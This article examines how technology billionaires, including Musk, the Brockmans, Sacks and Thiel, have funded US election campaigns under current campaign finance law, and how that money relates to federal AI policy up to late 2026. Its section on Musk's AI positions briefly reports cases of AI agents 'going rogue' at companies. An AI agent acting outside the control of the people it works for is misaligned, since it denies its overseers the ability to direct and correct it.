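# Technology billionaires in US elections and their effect on AI policy

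## Campaign money law and the AI rules in dispute

Since 2022, people who made their fortunes in technology have become some of the largest political donors in the United States. Several of them own, run or invest in artificial intelligence companies, and Congress and the state legislatures are now deciding what those companies must do. Before the November 2026 elections, some donors backed candidates who favor light regulation and a single national rulebook, while others, including the AI developer Anthropic, backed candidates who want stronger legal duties on AI developers. The Campaign Legal Center, in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups ahead of the vote. The Center campaigns for tighter limits on political money, and its total combines gifts from donors who were working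 against each other.

### How one person may spend without limit

Federal law caps what a person can give to a candidate but does not cap most other election spending. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, set the cap for 2025–2026 at $3,500 per election, according to its *Contribution limits* page. The primary and the general election count separately, so one donor could give a candidate $7,000. These limits applied through November 3, 2026, according to the law firm Covington's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025).

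Donors can give unlimited sums to a super PAC, a committee that can spend without limit on elections but cannot give to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, the largest super PAC network supporting light AI regulation (NOTUS, 2026). Each gift was almost 1,800 times the most that either could have given to a candidate.

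The gap between those two numbers comes from three court decisions. In 1974 Congress set a $1,000 limit on gifts to candidates and the same limit on independent expenditures, meaning money that someone spends to elect or defeat a named candidate without coordinating with any campaign. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Supreme Court upheld the limit on gifts and struck down the limit on independent spending. According to the FEC's *Buckley v. Valeo* summary, the Court reasoned that a large gift can buy a promise from a candidate, while independent spending is much less useful as a bribe. The Court also struck down the limit on candidates' spending of their own money, reasoning that self-funding makes them less dependent on others, so a rich person may spend any amount on their own campaign.

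Since 1976, a billionaire acting alone has been able to buy unlimited election advertising. Restrictions on company money and pooled money lasted until 2010, when both ended within about two months.

Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, had made a film about Hillary Clinton and wanted to pay cable companies to offer it on demand just before the 2008 primaries, but federal law banned corporate election spending. On January 21, 2010, the Supreme Court struck down the ban, holding that independent expenditures, even by corporations, do not cause corruption or the appearance of it. Corporations still may not give money to candidates, according to the FEC's summary of *Citizens United v. FEC*.

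SpeechNow.org, a group of individuals who wanted to pool their money for independent advertising, challenged the $5,000 limit on gifts to political committees. The trial judge upheld the limit, having found from the 2004 election that nominally independent groups with close party ties were well placed to sell access. The federal appeals court in Washington reversed that decision on March 26, 2010, which led to the creation of super PACs. According to the FEC's account of *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, the appeals court reasoned directly from *Citizens United* that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can a gift to a group that does nothing else. Its reasoning did not draw on the trial judge's evidence about 2004.

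### What the public gets to see

The same rulings upheld disclosure requirements. A super PAC must name its donors to the FEC, but nonprofit advocacy groups, many of them organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, generally do not have to. Leading the Future gave $5 million to a nonprofit arm of this kind, Build American AI. Such a group can run advertisements that name a candidate and praise or attack their record on AI. According to NOTUS, as long as the group avoids phrases like "vote for" or "defeat", it only has to give the government an annual tax filing with its total receipts.

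A sponsor must file a statement with the FEC naming certain contributors once it spends more than $10,000 in a year on broadcast, cable or satellite advertisements that name a federal candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. Outside those windows, a looser rule applies. Undisclosed money, often called "dark money", reached a record $1.9 billion in the 2024 election, according to Massoglia (2025) in *Money in Politics Roundup*, a publication of the Brennan Center for Justice, which favors tighter limits.

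Disclosure also comes late. Leading the Future and its affiliates raised money through the second half of 2025 but did not file reports covering the end of the year with the FEC until early 2026. The network announced that it had raised $125 million. Its three super PACs reported about $51 million of that, excluding transfers among themselves, and $50 million came from four people (the Brockmans and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz). The rest could be money in the nonprofit arm or unpaid pledges, but the filings do not show which. Candidates' campaigns must report faster near an election, filing a pre-election report and disclosing late contributions of $1,000 or more within 48 hours.

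The effect of campaign money depends a good deal on whether it is spent on a primary, in which a party's voters choose their nominee, or on the general election, in which the nominees face each other. Where one party is sure to win the seat, the primary in effect picks the member of Congress. A donor who cares about one issue and not about which party governs can have a lot of influence in such a primary, because the candidates agree on most other issues.

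### What changed for parties in 2026

On June 30, 2026, four months before the election, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (*NRSC v. FEC*) that Congress may not limit what a party spends in coordination with its own candidates. Coordination means spending in consultation with a candidate or at the candidate's request. The old limits for a national party ranged from $65,300 to $130,600 for a House candidate and from $130,600 to about $4.07 million for a Senate candidate, depending on the state.

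Justice Elena Kagan's dissent describes how a donor can now support a presidential candidate who forms a joint fundraising committee with the national party and all 50 state parties. The donor writes one check for $551,300, which covers $7,000 for the campaign, $44,300 for the national party and $10,000 for each state party. The state parties then pass their shares to the national party. Kagan cited one October day when the Alaska Republican Party received nearly $2.7 million from a Trump committee and sent the same amount to the national party. Before the ruling, the national party could spend little of that money on the candidate's own bills, but it can now pay for the candidate's advertising, pollster and rent.

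Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, answered that a donor who directs a party gift to a particular candidate breaks the "earmarking" rule, under which the gift counts against the candidate cap, and that disclosure makes such schemes easy to spot. He added that most states already let parties coordinate freely and that nobody had produced evidence of corruption there. He and Kagan disagree mainly about a donor who directs nothing but expects the money to reach the candidate. Kavanaugh does not consider that expectation circumvention, while Kagan holds that this is how circumvention works, because everyone involved knows where the money came from. Kavanaugh's safeguards also depend on enforcement by the FEC, which has not always been able to act. Massoglia reported in October 2025 that it had only two of its six commissioners and had lacked a quorum since May. The majority replied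 to complaints of weak enforcement by saying that the executive branch should enforce the rules better.

The ruling has a modest practical effect on the largest technology donors. It does not change what an individual may give to a candidate or a party (Covington, *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*, 2026). A check for $551,300 is less than a twentieth of one Brockman gift. The ruling also leaves in place the limits on coordination by outside groups, as the majority noted in a footnote. Donors can therefore give limited amounts to parties that coordinate with candidates, or unlimited amounts to outside groups that face limits on coordination. Lawyers at Skadden expected parties to become more attractive to donors while super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups stayed popular (Miles, Rothbloom and colleagues, *NRSC v. FEC*, 2026).

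The opinion matters more for how it defines corruption. The majority wrote that the only kind Congress may target is the direct exchange of official acts for money. Influence, access and gratitude do not count, however large the sums. A donor could therefore gain real influence over the rules for their own industry without doing anything the Court would consider corrupt.

### The AI rules at stake

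The central demand of AI donor groups that want light regulation is federal preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Leading the Future promised support to candidates of either party who would back a "national regulatory framework for AI", a phrase NOTUS called an industry euphemism for blocking state laws. A proposal that Congress rejected in 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing a range of laws, including those against discrimination by AI systems and manipulation of minors. Preemption would give companies one set of rules instead of many, but its effect on the public would depend on what Congress put in place of the state laws.

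Safety duties for developers of the most capable models can include testing for dangerous abilities, publishing a safety plan and reporting serious incidents. Donors who want stronger rules mostly want these duties. Separate liability rules determine whether the developer, the business using the system or nobody pays when an AI system does harm.

Data centers, which house the computers that run AI, cause local disputes over power bills, water and land. In a Gallup poll that the Campaign Legal Center cites, 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. Many voters already have a view on this question, unlike the other three, so donors on either side have to contend with opinions formed before any advertisement runs.

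### Whose money it is

"Tech money" includes payments from both individuals and companies. Andreessen and Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million of their own money to the super PAC Leading the Future. The AI search company Perplexity gave to the same super PAC, and Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Donald Trump's second inauguration.

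Company money under one person's control falls between the two. The investor Joe Lonsdale's $250,000 contribution to a Leading the Future affiliate came from a firm called Lonsdale Enterprises. On a much larger scale, Meta pledged tens of millions of dollars to each of two political groups in 2025, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds a majority of the shareholder votes. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court said that shareholders who dislike their company's politics can vote to change course, which it called corporate democracy. This remedy is weak where one person holds most of the votes.

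Donations linked to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, show why the sorting is hard. In October 2024 he gave $3,300, then the legal maximum, to each of two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, and he later gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration. A week before Trump took office, Tools for Humanity, another company that Altman co-founded, gave $5 million to the main pro-Trump super PAC. A count of gifts in Altman's name would omit that one, but attributing it to him would mean assuming that he made the decision, which Massoglia's account does not establish.

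The best evidence on what technology founders want from government in general comes from Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*. In February 2017 they wrote to 4,245 founders and chief executives drawn at random from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. They received 691 responses (16%) and excluded 88 from people who were neither US citizens nor residents. The respondents leaned heavily Democratic: 75% had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and 9% Trump. They also wanted higher taxes on the rich, and 82% backed universal healthcare even if it raised taxes. But 82% also thought the government should make it easier to fire workers, and 70% opposed regulating Uber like a taxi firm.

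Broockman and colleagues then asked people to choose among four combinations of views. The answers show how unusual the founders were:

| Closest to the respondent's view | Technology founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires in the general public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate business tightly, tax the wealthy for social programs | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 31.8% |
| Do not regulate tightly, tax the wealthy for social programs | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 30.3% |
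| Regulate tightly, do not tax for social programs | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 9.1% |
| Neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

The researchers tested whether self-interest explains the founders' dislike of regulation. They asked some respondents whether Uber's surge pricing was fair and others whether florists may fairly raise prices on a holiday. Founders approved of both almost unanimously (93% and 96%), though they had no stake in flowers. Computer science students at Stanford, who had no companies to protect yet, chose "do not regulate, do redistribute" at nearly the founders' rate (57%), against 39% of biology students. Broockman nonetheless told Stanford Graduate School of Business that at least some of the founders' views surely had to do with self-interest. This suggests that a founder who opposes AI regulation may well believe in the position, which also serves the founder's interests.

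The survey is much less informative about billionaires. The typical respondent was a millionaire running a company of about 100 people, and the questionnaire sorted wealth only into above and below $1 million, so the very rich cannot be studied separately. The questions on regulation covered labor, drones, self-driving cars and internet data, but not the duties of AI developers. Broockman and colleagues expected technology money to have influence mainly within the Democratic Party, as the richest technology entrepreneurs' donations had until then suggested, but by the 2024 election Andreessen and Horowitz were giving $7 million to a pro-Trump group. An average also cannot predict the behavior of the handful of people who write eight-figure checks, some of whom are now funding efforts to increase AI regulation.

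## Elon Musk and large gifts to presidents and parties

The most direct way for a technology billionaire to influence policy is to give money to a president or a party. The donor may want access (meetings, returned phone calls), a government post for themselves or an ally, or goodwill that could matter when a later decision affects their business. Such a gift can work without any promise in return, and without one it falls outside what the Supreme Court now counts as corruption.

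Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, has gone further than anyone else in making large political gifts. He gave more than $290 million in the 2024 election and about $486 million in the 2026 one. He has a stake in AI policy because SpaceX has a large AI business and his social network, X, has its own model, Grok.

### Do donors get more access?

Politicians tend to deny that donors get special treatment. Comparing donors with everyone else cannot settle the question, because people who give money are often well connected and might get a meeting anyway. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, a 2016 paper by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, used a randomized experiment to avoid this problem.

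Researchers worked with CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group, which asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its supporters from the member's district. All of these supporters had given money to political campaigns. Each office was randomly assigned to receive either an email describing the visitors as local campaign donors or an otherwise identical email describing them as local constituents.

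Congressional offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff 2.4% of the time when the email mentioned only constituents, and 12.5% of the time when it mentioned donors. Among senior officials in general, the supposed donors got a meeting three to four times as often as visitors described only as constituents. The word "donor" alone made the difference, since the offices did not know how much the visitors had given or to whom.

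The exact ratio is uncertain because the percentages rest on only about a dozen top-level meetings. Kalla and Broockman also measured who attended the meetings, not whether anyone later changed a vote. Their visitors were ordinary local donors dealing with Congress, whereas the largest technology donors deal with the president and party leaders. An eight-figure gift very likely brings at least as much access as a small one of unspecified size, but the experiment does not show how much more it brings or what happens in the meetings.

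### America PAC and the 2024 campaign

In 2024, Musk spent mainly through America PAC, a super PAC he founded that year. It spent around $200 million to help elect Donald Trump, and Musk supplied the vast majority of the money, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2024). Much of the effort went into paying canvassers to knock on doors and persuade likely supporters to vote.

An FEC opinion in March 2024 made canvassing by super PACs much more useful to the Trump campaign. Many lawyers had thought that the ban on coordinated advertising also made it risky for a super PAC to plan a canvass with a campaign. Texas Majority PAC, a group that supports Democrats, asked the FEC whether it could do so, and the FEC answered that it could. The coordination rules apply to "public communications", such as broadcast advertisements and mass mailings, and the FEC concluded that canvassers'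 scripts and leaflets are not in that category. A super PAC could therefore discuss with a campaign which doors to knock on and what to say there, without the cost counting as a gift to the candidate.

A Democratic group obtained the opinion, but Musk became its most prominent beneficiary. The Trump campaign, which raised its own money in capped gifts, could now leave much of its paid canvassing to a group whose one donor could give without limit, and spend the capped money on things only a campaign can do.

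America PAC also paid voters to sign a petition supporting the First and Second Amendments. It first offered $47 for each registered swing-state voter a signer referred, then $100 to signers in Pennsylvania, and from October 19 it gave $1 million a day to one signer. Federal law forbids paying people to register or vote, and critics argued that the payments did this in effect, because only registered voters could sign. Philadelphia's district attorney sued to stop the giveaway as an illegal lottery. The group's lawyers told the court that it had picked the winners as spokespeople rather than by chance, and the day before the election the judge let the giveaway continue.

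*Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election*, an account of the year-end filings, put the cost of the giveaways at more than $50 million. On the last day of 2024 alone, Musk gave America PAC $11.2 million earmarked for "petition incentives".

A trust in Musk's name gave $20.5 million to RBG PAC, a super PAC that ran advertisements presenting Trump as a moderate on abortion. The group formed so late in the campaign that it did not have to name its donor until December, after the election.

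### Government office and the break with Trump

A week after the election, Trump announced that Musk would help lead the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a task force for cutting federal spending. Porter (2026), in *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk's Election Failure Revealed*, writes that the campaign money helped Musk get the job. That seems likely, but Musk had also appeared at rallies with Trump and owned a large social network that promoted the campaign. Nobody can separate these contributions. The job gave Musk authority inside a government that his companies depend on. SpaceX relies on federal contracts, and Tesla wants quick approval for its self-driving cars (Gizmodo, 2026).

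Musk's first big election project after 2024 was unsuccessful. In April 2025, Wisconsin held a Supreme Court election that would decide whether the court had a liberal or conservative majority. Musk and groups that he funded spent more than $20 million supporting the conservative candidate, Brad Schimel. Shortly before the vote, Musk traveled to Green Bay and handed out two $1 million checks, and America PAC offered $100 to voters who signed a petition against "activist judges". Musk also had a business interest in the state's courts, because Tesla was suing to overturn a Wisconsin law that stops carmakers from owning dealerships. The liberal candidate, Susan Crawford, won by about ten points.

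In May, weeks after the defeat, Musk said he would do "a lot less" political spending. He then fell out with Trump as he left his government post. The dispute was over the tax and spending package that the White House was pushing through Congress, according to ABC News' *Musk regrets nearly $500 million midterm elections spending, says he's not MAGA* (2026). Musk attacked the package for adding to the deficit and wrote that Trump would have lost the election without him. Trump suggested that the government could cancel its contracts with Musk's companies. Musk announced a plan for a third party, and Congress passed the package anyway.

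The largest gift of the 2024 election thus bought neither a say over Trump's main bill nor lasting goodwill. Trump's choice of who would run NASA, one of SpaceX's most important customers, also seems to have followed the state of his relationship with Musk. In December 2024 he chose Jared Isaacman, a billionaire who had flown on SpaceX rockets and was close to Musk. He withdrew the nomination at the end of May 2025, as Musk was leaving the government, and nominated Isaacman again that November, when relations with Musk had improved. Trump said he withdrew the nomination because of Isaacman's ties to Democrats, so the connection with Musk is an inference from the dates.

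### Nearly half a billion dollars in 2026

Musk soon ended his retirement from political spending. By early February 2026, federal filings showed that he had given at least $20 million to the super PACs of the Republican leaders in Congress and another $5 million to MAGA Inc., the main pro-Trump super PAC (Gairola, *Elon Musk Is Powering GOP Once Again With His Big Donations*, 2026). In July, Musk's America PAC formally rejoined the Republican operation. Its spokesman, Andrew Romeo, told the *Washington Examiner* that the group was "excited to again be part of the team" (*Elon Musk PAC to 'team' up with GOP campaign apparatus*, 2026).

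Most of the money came later, between July and October 12, when Musk gave more than $276 million. This included $158 million to the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Republican Senate candidates, and $76 million to America PAC, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026). The Senate Leadership Fund received $75 million on September 9 and $83 million on September 23, according to The News International's *Elon Musk's $158 million GOP donations revealed in new federal election filings* (2026). These two payments became public in mid-October, about three weeks before the election.

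The table lists the main recipients. The MAGA Inc. figure comes from Gairola's February report. The others come from Mesa (2026), *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*, and run to October 14.

| Recipient | From Musk | What the group does |
|---|---|---|
| America PAC | $216 million | Republican turnout, with a large field campaign in Texas |
| Senate Leadership Fund | $168 million | Supports Republican Senate candidates |
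| Congressional Leadership Fund | $30 million | Supports Republican House candidates |
| Lone Star Liberty PAC | $10 million | Supported Ken Paxton for the Senate in Texas |
| Fight for Kentucky | $10 million | Supported Nate Morris for the Senate in Kentucky |
| MAGA Inc. | $5 million | Supports Trump and his allies |

Texas received the largest share. The Senate Leadership Fund transferred $158 million, the same amount as Musk's two September payments, to Texas PAC, which became the largest contributor on Paxton's side. Anyone who looked up only Texas PAC would have found the Fund's name, not Musk's. Some of Musk's money also went through United States of America Inc., a nonprofit he controls, and Mesa counted that money in his total of $445.6 million.

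News outlets have published two full totals of Musk's giving based on the reports that committees filed in early December. Bloomberg's is $486 million, quoted in Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026), and CNBC's is $515 million, quoted by Porter. Both seem to add the same $40.9 million in late gifts to different starting points. Bloomberg's seems to start from the $445.6 million in federal filings, and CNBC's from the $474 million that The New York Times had counted before the election in federal and state filings together, as *'I've done enough'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported. The higher total therefore probably includes state-level gifts, such as $5 million to Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas. Neither total subtracts the $20 million that America PAC returned to Musk after the election.

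By any of these counts, Musk was the largest donor of the election, giving about three times as much as the next largest, the industrialists Richard and Elizabeth Uihlein. Despite this spending, Paxton and Abbott lost, and Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The BBC counted 44 defeats among the 106 candidates Musk backed. In November Musk said he felt "pretty foolish" about spending so much and that the money had probably had a fairly minor effect, though he added that Republicans might have done much worse without it.

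The political scientist Alex Keena thinks this is the wrong way to judge the spending. Keena told Fortune that money mainly affects which issues a party talks about, and that a donor of Musk's size "basically gets to steer a political party" (Rogelberg (2026), in *'He basically gets to steer a political party'*). This is a reasonable point about large donors in general, but Keena did not name any positions that Republicans took up because of Musk and would otherwise have left alone. Musk's own attacks on Paxton's opponent, James Talarico, were largely about immigration, which Republicans were already talking about.

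### The Brockmans and David Sacks

Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, in the second half of 2025, as much as they gave to Leading the Future. Gairola reported that Musk gave MAGA Inc. $5 million. Musk spent far more in total, but mostly on Republican campaigns for Congress.

Rogelberg lists the Brockmans among the Republican Party's biggest donors, with $50 million. That figure equals the sum of the two gifts. If Rogelberg calculated it that way, it overstates their support for Republicans, because Leading the Future also has an arm that backs Democrats.

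Greg Brockman wrote in a post at the end of 2025 that he and his wife had begun donating that year to support policies that advance American innovation and constructive dialogue between the government and the technology sector. He later told *WIRED* that the giving served OpenAI's mission of making AI benefit humanity, which he regarded as bigger than any one company. He may well mean this, but "constructive dialogue" with the government also fairly describes what Kalla and Broockman would call access.

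Electoral motives explain the gift less well. Trump was not on the ballot in 2026 and cannot run for a third term, and MAGA Inc. already held $294 million going into the election year, according to Fox News' *Elon Musk intends to bankroll GOP campaigns ahead of midterm elections*. A donor who mainly wanted to win seats for AI-friendly candidates could have found a group that needed the $25 million more, but one who wanted the president to notice would have chosen MAGA Inc. Other rich donors also chose it. MAGA Inc. received $89 million from the 50 billionaire families that had spent the most by March 1, 2026, more than any other group, according to Americans for Tax Fairness, a progressive advocacy group (Fortune (2026)).

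David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had worked with Musk at PayPal, co-hosted a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home in June 2024 that reportedly raised about $12 million. That December, Trump named him White House "AI and crypto czar". The post did not need Senate confirmation, and Sacks kept his position at his investment firm, Craft Ventures, under White House waivers from conflict-of-interest rules. He became the administration's leading opponent of state AI laws and pushed for the executive order against them.

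Sacks has since given up the title of AI czar but still advises Trump on AI, according to *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026), an AFP report that The New Indian Express carried in September 2026.

Sacks helped to raise about a twenty-fifth of what Musk, the largest donor, gave in 2024, yet Sacks got the AI job and Musk got the budget job. Sacks also had relevant expertise, a popular podcast, a wide network in Silicon Valley and views that matched the administration's. The size of a gift seems to be a poor predictor of influence over AI policy in particular.

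### Musk's positions on AI rules

Musk has been calling for AI regulation for longer than most of the people who now fund campaigns over it. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and the same year he founded his own AI company, xAI. In August 2024 he supported California's SB 1047, saying that it was a tough call but that the state should probably pass the bill. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

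By then Musk was already funding Trump's campaign, as were Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm was among the bill's loudest opponents. Musk and two of Trump's other largest technology donors disagreed about the most important AI safety bill in the country, so a gift to Trump does not show what a donor thinks about AI.

The administration's policy then went the way Andreessen and Horowitz wanted. Trump repealed President Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day in office and later moved against state laws of the kind Musk had supported. An earlier version of the package that caused the break with Musk included a ban on enforcing state AI laws, but Musk's complaint was about the deficit. His 2024 gifts did not win support for rules like those in SB 1047, though there is no sign that he tried to use them for this.

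Musk's position on AI policy has become less clear. In September 2026, after companies reported a growing number of cases of AI agents going rogue, he joined calls to let safety measures catch up (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). That same month, he reportedly helped persuade Trump not to create a new body to oversee AI.

### Where the gifts can be linked to AI decisions

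Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed an industry-funded standards body that would test the most capable AI models before release. It was modeled on FINRA, the organization through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. *Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026), an article on an investment news site, relays a report that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia each spoke to Trump separately in early September and convinced him to back away from the proposal, arguing that it would entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That report comes closest to directly connecting a very large donor to a federal decision about AI.

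Musk could hold that view and still sincerely want safety rules, because his objection is to who would benefit from this design. He also had a lot of money at stake. In a single quarter, SpaceX put $15.8 billion of its $18.4 billion in capital spending into AI computing, and rules that slow the release of models would reduce the return on that investment.

Musk paid the Senate Leadership Fund $75 million on September 9, at about the time of the reported calls. Three things weaken the link that this timing suggests.

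First, something other than the calls may have stopped the plan. The administration had circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory body, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. If it stalled before the three men spoke to Trump, their calls only ended a proposal that was already failing.

Second, Trump apparently listened to Zuckerberg and Huang as much as to Musk, though they gave far less to his party. Their companies have made political gifts, but neither man appears near Musk among the largest individual donors. Presidents take calls from people who run trillion-dollar companies, including those who haven't made large donations.

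Musk also had other reasons to give. After the election he said, without mentioning AI, that he had wanted to prevent Democrats from gaining complete control of the federal government, and that he would not want a Republican supermajority either (Commander (2026), in *Elon Musk Says "I'm not MAGA" following devastating GOP midterm losses*). His businesses had other interests in a friendly government, such as a possible merger of SpaceX and Tesla, which Democrats had signaled they would examine closely. A party donor would also be expected to give heavily in September of an election year, particularly to a Senate race that the party was increasingly likely to lose.

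A White House lunch on September 29 illustrates the same difficulty. Trump posted a seating chart that put Huang on his right and Musk on his left. Brockman attended, but so did Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which was funding the other side of the AI debate. Running a leading AI company was evidently enough to get in. Amodei had recently called on the leading firms to slow down, and Musk had also urged caution, but Trump promised that day never to "stifle" the technology. The meeting produced a set of voluntary safety standards, which the companies' leaders signed with Trump (CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026)).

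A source told Semafor that Zuckerberg had shaped Trump's AI industry pledge, and that he had started thinking about it at a White House state dinner the week before (Gold, 2026, *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*). This is a clear case of access leading to policy, though it is much less clear that a gift produced the access.

The evidence indicates that large technology donors and the heads of large technology companies can put their case on AI to the president in person, and that the administration's decisions have mostly suited those who want light regulation. It does not show that the decisions would have been different without the gifts. Trump's allies had promised to undo Biden's AI policy before most of Musk's money arrived, and Sacks, who had given far less, was in a better position to influence the details.

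Giving this much to one party also carries a risk. Democrats, who take over both chambers of Congress in January 2027, have promised to investigate Musk's companies and his ties to Trump. They will be able to issue subpoenas without the president's agreement, so for the next two years the gifts may bring Musk more scrutiny than help from Congress.

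## Choosing candidates and running for office

Musk gave most of his money to a party whose candidates were already on the ballot. A donor can also spend less by backing a person before the party has chosen its nominee. Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir and was an early investor in Facebook, did this for the 2022 Senate elections. He backed two men who had worked for his investment firms and had never held office. JD Vance won in Ohio and is now vice president, while Blake Masters lost in Arizona.

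### Thiel's two candidates

In March 2021 Thiel gave $10 million to Protect Ohio Values, a super PAC that Vance's supporters had formed a month earlier. Vance, the author of the memoir *Hillbilly Elegy*, had not yet said he would run. Thiel added $3.5 million in spring 2022 and another $1.5 million after Donald Trump endorsed Vance, for a total of about $15 million. Axios (2022) reported that almost all of the super PAC's money came from Thiel.

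Early money counts for more in a crowded primary than late money does in a general election. Most people vote for their usual party in November regardless of advertising. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so voters rely on names they know, and a newcomer has to spend money to become known. A candidate can also win without a majority, as Vance did in his primary with about 32% of the vote. Money that arrives a year ahead pays for polls, staff and research, which help convince endorsers and other donors that the candidate can win.

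The family of the hedge fund billionaire Robert Mercer also gave to the Thiel-funded super PAC backing Vance in Ohio, and The Washington Times (2021) suggested that gifts this large could warn other candidates off. Josh Mandel, a former state treasurer, ran anyway, as did Matt Dolan, whose family owns the Cleveland Guardians baseball team and funded a super PAC for him. Mandel's campaign criticized Vance for Thiel's money, and its manager said that "a board member of Facebook" was funding Vance, according to Axios' *A political bogeyman of Silicon Valley* (2021).

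Protect Ohio Values also did work that a campaign would normally do for itself. According to a complaint to the FEC, the group posted campaign material on a little-known page on Medium, a free publishing site. The complaint cites a Politico report that the material was intended for Vance's own committee. A super PAC may not coordinate its advertising with a candidate, but the candidate's staff can read a public web page without contacting the super PAC.

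Polls in March 2022 showed Vance well behind two rivals despite Thiel's money. Trump endorsed him in mid-April and he won the primary less than three weeks later, so the endorsement was probably decisive. But Thiel may have helped him get it. Vance had called himself a "Never Trump" conservative in 2016, and Thiel took him to meet Trump in early 2021. Without Thiel's money, Vance might also have dropped out long before Trump made his choice.

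In Arizona, Thiel followed much the same plan for Masters, an executive at Thiel's investment firm and foundation. The Daily Beast reported that Thiel had supplied $15 million of the $16.2 million raised by Saving Arizona PAC, which had only 52 individual donors. Trump endorsed Masters too, and Masters won the August primary with about 40% of the vote. In November he lost to the Democratic incumbent, Mark Kelly, by about five points.

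J.D. Vance and Blake Masters both had Peter Thiel's money and Donald Trump's endorsement in their 2022 Senate races, so neither can explain why only Vance won. Ohio was more Republican than Arizona and its seat was open, whereas Masters had to beat a sitting senator. The Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, spent around $30 million on Vance but canceled its planned advertising in Arizona. Thiel's $15 million could make someone a serious contender for a nomination, but the party's donors paid for much of the general election. Early money doesn't always win a primary. The cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried spent heavily that year on a first-time candidate in Oregon, who lost.

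### Vance on AI regulation

Three weeks after he became vice president, Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and he compared AI to the invention of the steam engine (Adamson and Madhani 2025, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*). He also promised that the law would treat "Big Tech" the same as "little tech," Andreessen Horowitz's name for startups (Blaze Media, *JD Vance vows to implement an 'America First' approach to AI*).

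By September 2026 some of the leading AI companies were asking for rules. Vance told reporters that there were "obviously risks to AI", but that companies begging the government to regulate them felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". He wanted to "regulate smartly" and stay ahead of China, and he did not endorse a pause in development (Prokerala's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026)). He also told developers not to build "Frankenstein" and then ask for regulation (Times of Oman's *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026)). In October he compared the push to regulate AI with the authorities' response to COVID-19, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported.

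Thiel's donations probably did not cause Vance to take his positions on AI. Thiel gave the money in 2021 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made AI regulation a major political issue. The two men broadly agree, since Thiel has also criticized AI regulation, but a donor who backs a former employee is likely to choose someone who already shares his views. Thiel's backing does explain why Vance was a senator in 2024, when Trump needed a running mate. Musk and David Sacks reportedly urged Trump to choose him.

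Vance also seems to have held his view before he joined the administration. At a Senate hearing in July 2024, days before Trump picked him, he argued that large technology companies talk up the dangers of AI to get regulation that protects them from competitors. He made the same argument two years later in his "Trojan horse" remark.

Trump's own position probably explains most of what the government has done on AI. His administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI through a Justice Department task force and a push for federal preemption (The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026)). Another Republican vice president would very likely have supported this. On the day of Vance's "Trojan horse" remark, Trump called recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax" and a "SICK conspiracy" (Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* (2026)).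 Vance's comments were milder, perhaps because of his obvious interest in the next presidential election. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, reads his half-skeptical tone as a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism, though this is a commentator's guess about motives.

### Candidates who paid for themselves

Rich people can also run for office themselves, and there is no legal limit on how much of their own money they can spend on their campaigns. Meg Whitman, a former chief executive of eBay, spent about $144 million of her own money on the 2010 race for governor of California, nearly ten times what Thiel later spent on Vance. She won the Republican primary against Steve Poizner, who had also made a fortune in technology and spent about $24 million of it. She then lost the general election by about 13 points to Jerry Brown, a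 Democrat who had already served two terms as governor.

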